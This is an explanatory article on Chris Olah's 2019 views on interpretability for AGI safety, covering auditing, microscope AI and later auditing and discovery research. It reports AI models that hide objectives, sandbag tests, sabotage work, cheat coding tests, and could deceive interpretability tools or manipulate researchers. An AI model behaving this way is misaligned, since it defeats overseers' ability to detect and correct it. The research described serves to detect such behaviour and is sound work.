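# Chris Olah's views on AGI safety (2019) and the debate over whether advanced AI can be understood from the inside

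## How did Olah think that looking inside AI systems would make them safe?

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher known for his work on interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to learn how it produces its outputs. Researchers in 2019 also called this transparency. At that time Olah led the Clarity team at the AI developer OpenAI, and he had previously worked at Google Brain. He had thought a good deal about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything people can do, but almost none of his thinking was on record. On 1 November 2019, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, under the name evhub, published an account of it called *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI do what people want.

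Hubinger based the post on long exchanges with Olah and warned at the top that everything in it was his own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He asked readers to credit anything new in it to a circle of colleagues around *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, and added that not everyone in that circle would agree with him, especially about safety. A later reviewer valued the content but found the genre "a weird intellectual ghostwriting". Hubinger mostly says when he is adding a view of his own, so readers can tell his views from Olah's.

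A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the errors and repeatedly adjusting the weights a little until the errors are small. The trained network, or model, comes with no written account of how it does its job. Interpretability researchers try to supply that account in terms of features, the patterns or concepts that a network represents internally, such as a curve, a dog's head or a topic. The Clarity team found, for example, that image networks often detect left-facing dogs and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. Olah's optimism rested on image classifiers, which attach labels to pictures and were the networks that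 researchers understood best in 2019.

In this debate, an agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions to reach goals. Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue a different goal. Continuous takeoff means that AI abilities grow without a sudden jump, so people can learn from each generation of systems and apply those lessons to the next.

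Hubinger lists four ways Olah expected interpretability to help, in Olah's order of importance. People could audit models before using them, design models deliberately, and give models feedback on how they reach their answers. The fourth was "microscope AI", a model that people study for the knowledge inside it instead of letting it act.

### Auditing before deployment

Auditing a model means inspecting it for hidden faults before anyone uses it. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a free second shot in a friendly game of golf. Developers train a model and then examine it with every interpretability tool they have. If they find that it has learned a dangerous proxy, a goal that matched the intended one in training but may differ from it later, they can discard the model and start again, losing only the cost of training. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), a later post on the Clarity team's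 work, gives the example of an AI built to run a paperclip factory. People look inside, see that it has been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to put it in charge of the factory.

Olah preferred to audit systems throughout their development as they grew more capable, rather than only just before deployment. Continuous takeoff matters here because it would make faults found in one generation a guide to the next. *Transparency and AGI safety* goes further, arguing that because learning is gradual, developers could in principle stop training while a model was still acquiring a dangerous ability. It concedes that transparency precise enough for this was still a long way off.

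Hubinger says the second chance exists only as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools, and names deceptive alignment as the case where this condition might not hold. Auditing is therefore a remedy for ordinary faults, but an uncertain one for deceptive alignment, which worries safety researchers most.

The Clarity team tested its tools with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a working network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what the first one changed. The second researcher may use interpretability tools but may not look at the images the network gets wrong. This rule is central to the game because a dangerous fault in a real system may produce no visible errors until it is too late. The team wanted tools that catch problems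 reliably, without having to "get lucky". Olah hoped that success against a human opponent would carry over to faults that nobody had planted.

### Deliberate design and feedback on process

The second benefit concerns how people build models. In 2019, researchers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored well on benchmarks, which are standard tests. With much better tools, they could work out why a model succeeds, use that knowledge to improve it, and learn how it is likely to fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change, and he compared machine learning to bridge building. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not worry about a bigger pile, but after watching an engineer analyse a structure properly, they would notice when the analysis was missing. In machine learning, it was normal to know nothing about a model's workings, and Olah thought that once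 even partial understanding became common, people would find the remaining ignorance alarming.

Olah said in the comments that this was still far off. Researchers learn little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the score went up or down, and they could learn much more by looking inside the model. His team had found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1, an image classifier, which suggested adding neurons there to improve the model's recognition of shape. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Olah's best example of a success was removing checkerboard patterns from images that networks generate, which he said had helped more with getting models to do what people intended than with improving any benchmark score.

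The third benefit, feedback on process, comes from using the tools during training. Normally the training program scores only a model's output. If people can see how the model arrived at that output, they can penalise or reward the process too, much as a teacher marks a pupil's working as well as the answer. Olah and his coauthors had argued for this in an earlier article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Human feedback on outputs cannot correct a fault that barely shows in the situations where people give feedback, but the same fault may be visible in the model's decision process, and then people can train against it. They also warned that this kind of training optimises the model to look right in the interface, and that "this may lead to the model fooling us". Hubinger repeats the warning, and people later disputed whether the danger ruins the proposal.

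Hubinger was himself interested in oversight, and thought that feedback on process could be a "big boon" when the overseer is a human assisted by AI, because the training objective could then reward a model for being transparent to that overseer. He connected this with model diffing, a method the Clarity team was developing to compare two models and describe their differences using high-level concepts instead of millions of changed weights. An overseer could use it on successive snapshots of one model to follow how training was changing it.

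### Reforming machine learning

Most of this depended on people doing research that the field did not reward. Olah wanted machine learning to resemble other sciences, with a large share of researchers cataloguing what models do, such as which circuits recur across networks, and fewer competing for the top benchmark score. He saw two sources of recruits.

Olah thought existing researchers might switch to interpretability because it offered easy early discoveries and suited traditional scientific values. It also needed little computing power, so smaller groups could stay relevant once only a few laboratories could afford to train the largest models. Career incentives were the obstacle, because hiring and promotion depended on conference papers, which reviewers judged mainly by benchmark records. Olah had founded *Distill* as an "adapter" between academic publishing and interpretability work.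 It looked enough like an academic journal for its articles to count, but it published visualisations and plain explanations, with the interactive diagrams that interpretability work often needs.

The other source of researchers was neuroscience and systems biology, where people already trace circuits and pathways in animals and cells. Olah believed that their standards of evidence and skill at spotting recurring patterns would carry over to the study of AI systems. In return, they would get funding, easier experiments and many discoveries still to be made.

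Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later for the forum's retrospective on 2019, found the argument about small groups the most intriguing part of the plan. He was less enthusiastic about *Distill*, because the reward for the effort still seemed poor compared with other work an enterprising researcher could do. A reader later suggested in the discussion that the prediction about small groups had come true. The reply was "Sort of?", on the grounds that interpretability is cheaper than training big models, but small groups can't access the biggest ones and can do plenty of other research on the models they have.

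### How auditors have done since

Filan accepted the first three benefits as good reasons to do the research, and he asked how successful auditors had been at the game. The fullest evidence comes from blind versions that several groups have run on language models since 2025. In the 2019 game, the Clarity team's auditor had only interpretability tools, whereas the later auditors could usually question the model as well. The later experiments therefore measure how much looking inside the model adds to conversation and other outside tests.

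Olah and Hubinger, who both worked at the AI developer Anthropic by then, were among the coauthors of the first, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

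People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so Anthropic next gave the game to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the goal. This is the result most favourable to Olah's case, although the researchers had developed their agents on the same game.

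A test on one model proves little. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted the behaviours using either transcripts that demonstrate them or documents that describe them, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if at least one was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the most effective tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool needed no access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text.

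The five interpretability tools helped less. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models, and where the concealment training was stronger, the investigator did three to four points worse with them than with chat alone. Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't always make good use of what the tools found. One model had learned to write programs that cheat to pass tests. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The same tool worked well in another case, where it found features about AI governance and raised detection of a hidden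 bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the outside methods reached 15.

Better engineering has improved honesty steering, one of the benchmark's weakest tools, which alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a redesigned version that uncovered the behaviour in roughly 83% to 91% of cases on the document-trained models, against 42% to 44% without steering. That is still only about as good as the raw-text method, which had scored 83% to 87% on the same kinds of model.

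In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. Their investigator reached 59% across the benchmark, against 44% for the best tool that reads or alters a model's internal activity. They put the next-best method of any kind at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, which would cut the lead to about one point. The adapter is also quite different from what Olah had in mind, because the auditor reads the model's own report instead of examining its parts.

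The benchmark calls for some caution. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of its smaller models, and only 7 showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass. An auditor who fails on one of the other six may have had little to find.

Anthropic has since played the game with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), including Hubinger, presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The target, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that led it to put chocolate into every recipe, among other odd behaviors. According to the technology vendor Noqta, auditors using the tool identified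 the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the alternatives. If those figures are right, the tool more than quadrupled the success rate, but auditors still failed in most attempts.

One condition is that the model must not be deceiving the tools. No experiment has tested this on a model that schemes against its auditors of its own accord, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, came closer than most. A red team trained some models to hide their abilities in tests and gave others harmless quirks as decoys. The auditors could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better than reading transcripts until the decoy quirks set off false alarms. The most useful method was to train the suspect model briefly on a correct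 answer and see whether its performance jumped.

By contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used models that sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. A human auditor and an AI assistant correctly identified three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours, relying on what the models did in test conversations. The AI assistant alone found only one of the saboteurs.

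Olah's other assumption, that skill at finding planted faults would carry over to natural ones, has held up less well. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that nobody had implanted. One model, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI predictor then had to judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and a third tool that answers questions about internal activity had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none of them improved the predictions here.

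Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted fault tends to show up inside a model as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that are out of place. A natural behaviour is usually caused by an ordinary detail of the prompt, and the tools listed the detail and the behaviour without connecting them. Their test is a stand-in for real audits, since anyone able to run the model could make the edit and see the result. It also barred the predictor from intervening on the model's internals, so methods that do intervene might still find the missing connection.

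## Could an AI be used as a microscope instead of an agent?

Olah thought people worried about AI safety had accepted too quickly that somebody has to build agents. His alternative was microscope AI, the last benefit on his list. Developers would train a predictive model to fill in or continue data such as text, weather records or DNA sequences, then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned about that data. People would use this knowledge to decide what to do. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* allows for some automation at this last step, but the predictive model itself never acts.

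Olah used Google Translate to explain the difference. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using it as an oracle, an AI system that people consult for answers. To translate well, the network must also have learned a great deal about how the two languages work, but users see almost none of this knowledge. A microscope would be an interface that let a linguist study it directly, without requesting any translations.

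The idea is older than the 2019 post. In his essay "Visualizing Representations", Olah had compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope, which teaches people a little about the telescope and much more about the stars. He argued that understanding a model must imply understanding the data it works on. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he said that the proposal was deeply influenced by Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had published related ideas in *Distill*. He also said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

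Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents. He mostly agreed with the essayist Gwern, who argues in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that agents will outperform systems that only inform people. But he thought people might still use microscopes if machine learning as a field turned away from agents or, failing that, if the largest AI coalition had both very good interpretability tools and a long lead over its nearest rival. That coalition could then keep using microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe.

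Hubinger returned to the question in 2020 and asked which jobs a microscope could do. It would be little use for controlling a robot, or for making decisions so numerous and minor that nobody would hire a person to make them. But if the main use of advanced AI were to make a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, a human informed by the microscope might be good enough. People might also learn enough from the microscope to build other systems safely.

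### The dispute over safety

The commenter Ofer asked whether the proposal assumed that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, is more dangerous than training on prediction. Olah said yes, because agents trained this way raise a much wider range of accident concerns. Ofer also asked why a microscope would be safer than an oracle. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, answered that people must somehow give an oracle an incentive to answer usefully, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah agreed that this was his reason.

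Ofer replied that a microscope needs training too. A language model is trained to predict the next word, which gives it an incentive to produce useful answers, just as an oracle has. It becomes a microscope only through how people use it afterwards, so the training itself has to be safe. This objection holds because, if training can produce a model with dangerous goals, it does so before anyone looks inside. Gurkenglas is still partly right, since a person who reads a model's internals does not have to rely on what the model reports. That advantage lasts only while the internals are not misleading, and auditing is limited by the same condition.

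Gurkenglas also proposed telling the model almost nothing about the universe. For example, it might learn to play an abstract game, and researchers would study it for lessons about AI design. Any attack it devised could not then exploit particular facts about humans. Steven Byrnes, another participant, thought this might be safer but would make the model much less useful, because it would not understand things like what causes Alzheimer's disease.

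Byrnes thought the safety came instead from using a system that does not model the consequences of its own outputs. Such a system cannot plan to manipulate or deceive anyone, because planning requires predicting what its outputs will do. No agent can have this property, since even a robot vacuuming a floor has to predict the effects of its motor commands, but an oracle could. Byrnes wanted people to build the interface separately instead of letting training create it, and he thought interpretability tools were as good an interface as any. He considered it an open question whether there is a safe way to train the underlying model. He had half-joked elsewhere about burying the computer in a bunker, training the model, cutting the power and digging it up to inspect it. Even then, he said, an ambitious system might have left booby traps on the hard drive.

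In his 2020 version, Hubinger tries to close this gap by using the tools during training. Developers would check that the model was only predicting, and would halt if they found it searching for ways to achieve something. Hubinger doubted that anyone could cleanly separate predicting from this kind of searching. To answer "what is the best action for this person in this situation?", a model probably has to search for the best action. The tools would also have to detect the search before the model became able to hide it.

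A reader asked what would stop people from training a system by reinforcement learning, disconnecting it from anything it could act on, and then inspecting it. No one answered directly. The closest thing to an answer was a warning that a large enough training run might be dangerous even on an isolated computer, for instance if researchers looked at the learned parameters and were manipulated by what they saw. The reader was right that people can use such a system as a microscope, and the best-known example, a chess program, was trained this way. But using the system as a microscope does not make its training any safer. Ofer's objection applies more strongly here because Olah considered reinforcement learning the riskier kind of training.

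### Go and chess

Even a safe microscope AI is of little use if people can't learn anything worthwhile by examining it. In his review, Filan proposed the game of go as a test. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had been freely available for some time, and they had changed how people played. Players copied the programs' corner sequences and used their estimates of winning chances to review games, but they learned all of this from the programs' outputs. Filan knew of nobody who had learned anything new about go by examining a program's internals, although a few researchers had tried to visualise them. Nobody knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of go that people have worked out fully. Filan could not tell whether the method had failed or too few people had tried it.

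Chess has since provided a better test. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not already have.

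The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and rates one highest. They took that line and a worse one, and searched for a vector *v* that satisfied *v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻* at each step, where *z⁺* is the network's activity along the top-rated line and *z⁻* its activity along the worse one. To keep the concept simple, they chose the qualifying vector whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values.

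Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. Next, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept only the concepts they could rebuild better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

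Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked through puzzles based on three or four concepts. They first solved a set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would have chosen. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15, or from 25% to 47% overall. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

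In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmaster had missed this use of it.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers tested the earlier version of AlphaZero, it learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. The evidence that the concepts were new is the researchers' own measure and the comments of the players, who described some ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

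The experiment also falls short of what Olah described, because the grandmasters learned by studying AlphaZero's moves, much as go players had done. The researchers used its internals to identify which positions belonged together, but they could not give the grandmasters a written statement of any concept, because the method does not produce one. The experiment therefore answers Filan only in part, by showing that looking inside a program can help a teacher choose better lessons.

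### Discoveries from scientific models

By 2025, interpretability researchers used the term "microscope AI" for almost any attempt to train a network on a data set and then examine the network for patterns that people had missed. Few scientists could do this, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the science in question. There was also little demand for it. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that people mostly judge scientific models by their predictions and seldom treat them as a source of new concepts.

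The strongest claim of a discovery concerns Alzheimer's, the disease Byrnes had mentioned. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The study examined Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it, and had used to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in blood. Using a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire found that nine of the model's features accounted for most of the detection, and that all nine tracked fragment length. Goodfire had expected the chemical marks to matter most. Researchers already used fragment length in work on detecting cancer, but had not studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

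Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths, trained it on 81 people and tested it on 25 from a separate study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would rank the person with Alzheimer's higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers based on the chemical marks or on the cells the DNA came from scored 55% and 54%. With so few people, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals for fragment length (56% to 95%) and the chemical marks (29% to 79%) overlap considerably.

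Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The hypothesis seems to have been new, and it came from the model's internals, but it has not yet been independently confirmed. The same team tested it on a second, separate group of patients, and validation in larger groups was still under way. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Even if the result holds up, it provides a marker of Alzheimer's, which is less than the cause Byrnes had in mind.

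Results from models of single cells are more mixed. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features found by the sparse autoencoders matched entries in standard biological databases. These matches confirm that the models had learned real biology, but they are not new discoveries. The models held very little information about which genes control which others. Using data from several tissues barely helped, with a positive result for only 5 of the 48 gene-controlling proteins tested.

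*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports more success with one of these models. It describes an algorithm for analysing how blood cells develop, extracted from scGPT's internals and competitive with existing methods. The paper presents it as the first such algorithm obtained from a foundation model through interpretability. The new contribution is a tool for studying blood cells, and outside groups have not yet confirmed how well it works.

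*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that these mixed results have a common cause: interpretability explains the model, which may not contain the mechanism that scientists are looking for. In the paper's starkest example, researchers trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits accurately but had not learned Newton's mechanics, so no interpretability tool could have found the law of gravity in them. The paper concludes that developers must encourage models to learn reusable mechanisms during training, because nobody can later extract mechanisms that a model hasn't learned.

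This counts against Gurkenglas's claim that a microscope cannot help but understand. It counts less against Olah's earlier, more modest claim that understanding a model implies understanding its data, because genes that are active together are a real pattern in the data even when neither controls the other. A microscope can reveal such patterns and help scientists decide what to test, but they still need experiments to find out what causes the patterns.

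### How the competition turned out

Olah was right to expect developers to favor agents over microscopes. By late 2026 the leading models worked as agents and produced discoveries as outputs for people to check. Neither of his conditions had been met, since the field had not turned away from agents and no leading developer had used its position to rely on microscopes instead.

Agents have taken over some of the inspection. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an agent system that proposes and tests hypotheses about how other AI models work, while people set its goals and the standards for judging its results. The system draws on a map of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. One finding is that unsafe traits can pass between models that handle more than one kind of data, through training data that appear entirely safe. This is microscope work in a sense, but it requires an agent, so it gives up the main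 safety advantage Olah hoped for.

Alzheimer's research has moved in the same direction. The Picower Institute at MIT describes a system called FINGERPRINT that combines specialised agents with foundation models, one of which has identified candidate markers for the stage before symptoms appear. The AD Data Initiative, which funds work on the disease, ran a prize competition for agentic AI in which two teams shared first place. One had built an AI "co-scientist" that plans and carries out research on its own. The other was Prima Mente, whose model was the source of Goodfire's fragment-length result.

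## Can people understand the insides of advanced models?

Auditing and microscope AI both depend on people being able to work out what a model is doing internally. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports that Olah was confident they could, and that he saw this as one of his biggest differences from many other safety researchers, who doubted that very strong interpretability was possible.

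### Reverse compilation

Olah imagined turning a trained network into code that a person could understand, roughly the reverse of what a compiler does when it translates readable code into machine instructions that people mostly can't read. The code might be gigantic, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the model. Much other interpretability research aimed only to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah thought his approach could work because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and anyone willing to put in enough work, even inspecting every neuron, could understand them all.

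Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what "faithful" meant. Dai thought a network and ordinary code couldn't give identical outputs for every input, because networks are continuous and code is discrete. Dai also wasn't sure how code could capture a network's important elements. Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that exactly identical outputs are nearly impossible because of how computers round numbers. Goh's working definition was an interpretable network that could replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights or delete any that made no difference, but the team did not want an interpretable approximation. Goh also thought people could understand continuous calculations, since they already understand numerical algorithms for processing images.

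Dai suggested starting with a toy network of about 100 neurons, and Goh replied that the team was already making progress on a fairly sophisticated vision model. The reply did not address Dai's other worry, that training a model, translating it into code and then correcting its reasoning through feedback seemed to amount to "programming by nudging", a very inefficient way to write a program. Dai wondered whether Olah was assuming that future models would learn from far less feedback.

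### The curve

Reverse compilation is only useful for AGI if it still works on very capable models. Olah used a graph to show how interpretable he expected models to be at different levels of strength. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because people can read their coefficients directly. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Still stronger models can express the right concepts, so he expected interpretability to rise again until about human-level performance. Beyond that, he expected it to fall because the models' concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people.

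The evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker image classifier. If the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger himself thought that the final fall reflects only the limits of a human overseer, and that if AI systems assisted the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or at least plateau at a high level.

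Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's go program, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only offer "wild speculation" without a lot of time to study it. He assumed it had abstractions that human players lack, since even ordinary image classifiers have some that are new to people. Studying those classifiers had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart, for example. But he hoped that people could still understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. If so, the curve would fall gradually, as useful concepts take more and more work to learn. The later AlphaZero experiment, in which the grandmasters improved, gives this some support.

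Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had reached a similar view before hearing of Olah's. In an interview that Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, he guessed that AI systems would become more interpretable as they started using human concepts, and would eventually find better concepts that are alien to people. He thought systems ten times more intelligent than humans would probably still use concepts people can understand, and that people should have those systems oversee much stronger ones. The two researchers' agreement only slightly supports the curve, since neither had evidence from models nearly that strong.

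### The dispute over tractability

Ben Pace, another commenter on the post, thought researchers were judging the problem by how their own work had gone. Olah had made steady progress and saw no principled reason for it to stop. Pace said Jessica Taylor, by contrast, had failed to make progress on the understandability of machine learning systems and saw no reason to expect full success.

This misdescribes Taylor's post, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, which is about eight theoretical problems in aligning advanced machine learning systems, such as how to give a system goals about the outside world. Taylor uses "understandability" to mean whether outsiders can follow the research. The post doesn't discuss reading the internals of networks, so Taylor's lack of progress is not evidence against Olah. One of its lessons even favours him. Taylor had chosen problems that seemed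 important and plausibly solvable, but came to think it was better to choose problems based on a strong intuition that they can be solved. Olah had that kind of intuition, though Taylor warned that such intuitions can be wrong.

Pace also quoted Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that a few failed attempts show little about how hard a problem is, because people often solve such problems after ten years of effort. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports that Christiano applied this to unsolved safety problems in general and was relatively optimistic about interpretability. Shah questioned whether the argument extends beyond the clean algorithmic problems Christiano had in mind, since AI risk has no formal statement that avoids intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". Interpretability has a similar difficulty, because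 Dai and Goh first had to settle what would count as understanding a network.

Olah accepted Pace's description of his optimism. He said that people usually responded to his progress on vision models by saying that some other kind of model would be different, such as models that use language, plan, learn by reinforcement or are very large. He thought this concern was reasonable and that his work might well stall. But he recalled that in 2013 nobody expected so much progress on vision models, and many people thought that really understanding them was impossible. He argued that critics would underestimate what was possible if they kept moving to a new kind of model whenever researchers understood the last one. Olah also said that his first three years or so had included many false starts, such as trying to visualise very small networks, and that the beauty of the subject probably motivated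 him more than optimism did.

The 2013 example shows that experts can be too pessimistic about interpretability, but not whether language models or planning systems are as easy to understand as image classifiers. In his review a year later, Filan wrote that the strongest argument against the whole line of work was that it might not be tractable, and he found the post's evidence weak. Advanced image classifiers seemed to use nearly human concepts, but nobody had explained how the networks construct them. One popular technique generates an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. When the search is wide enough, it produces bizarre, unrecognizable pictures, which suggested to Filan that researchers didn't know what the neurons represented.

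Filan also argued that a model can use simple concepts that are still hard to find inside it. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. By then Olah's team had published detailed explanations of parts of a vision model, but they had inspected the weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale. Readers who weren't already convinced would have to defer to the optimistic researchers.

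### Later evidence on the curve

Olah later asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 and described it as a "vague intuition". He still saw a rough trend in vision models. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and very hard to understand with one. Larger networks such as AlexNet and InceptionV1 become gradually clearer. But these observations were not systematic, and he listed several possible causes besides confused concepts. For example, weaker models might be memorising quirks of easy data sets, or the pattern might be peculiar to vision.

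Another possible cause was superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few features are active at once, because the combinations then rarely interfere. But each neuron belongs to many combinations and responds to unrelated things, which makes it hard for researchers to interpret. Olah thought superposition was the main obstacle in language models, because each of their features tends to be active on fewer inputs than a vision model's, which makes it easier for features to share neurons. Inspecting every neuron, as he had proposed in 2019, would then reveal fragments of many features rather than whole features.

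*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest test of whether vision models become easier to understand with scale. The researchers chose 767 units, roughly equivalent to neurons, from nine image models and recruited more than 1,900 online workers. For each unit, workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

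With photographs as examples, workers were right about 80% of the time on every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest designs were slightly harder. The two new images were at first the most extreme ones available. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images on two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were computer-generated images of the kind Filan distrusted.

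These results are evidence against the rising part of the curve, but they aren't conclusive. AlexNet was not among the nine models, so the experiment doesn't test Olah's original comparison, only whether the trend continued after InceptionV1. The largest model had 89 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The test also relies on the assumption that models store one feature per unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. If a model spreads its features over many units, people could fail the test even if the features are clear. The workers' success shows that single units carry some meaning, but the test can't measure how well people would understand the model with tools that look at combinations of units.

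Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at Goodfire, disputes the superposition explanation. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to architectural problems and weak tools. When researchers first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of them are interpretable with later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data. Cammarata also reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

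If this is right, InceptionV1 was clearer because it was better designed, and model strength was the wrong variable for the curve's horizontal axis. But Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and it fits poorly with the finding that newer vision models were no clearer to ordinary people. An expert who has studied neurons for months may see patterns that a worker with 18 example images would miss, or may be too generous about what counts as interpretable. Filan's objection still applies, because knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how the network computes that response.

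### Models trained to be interpretable

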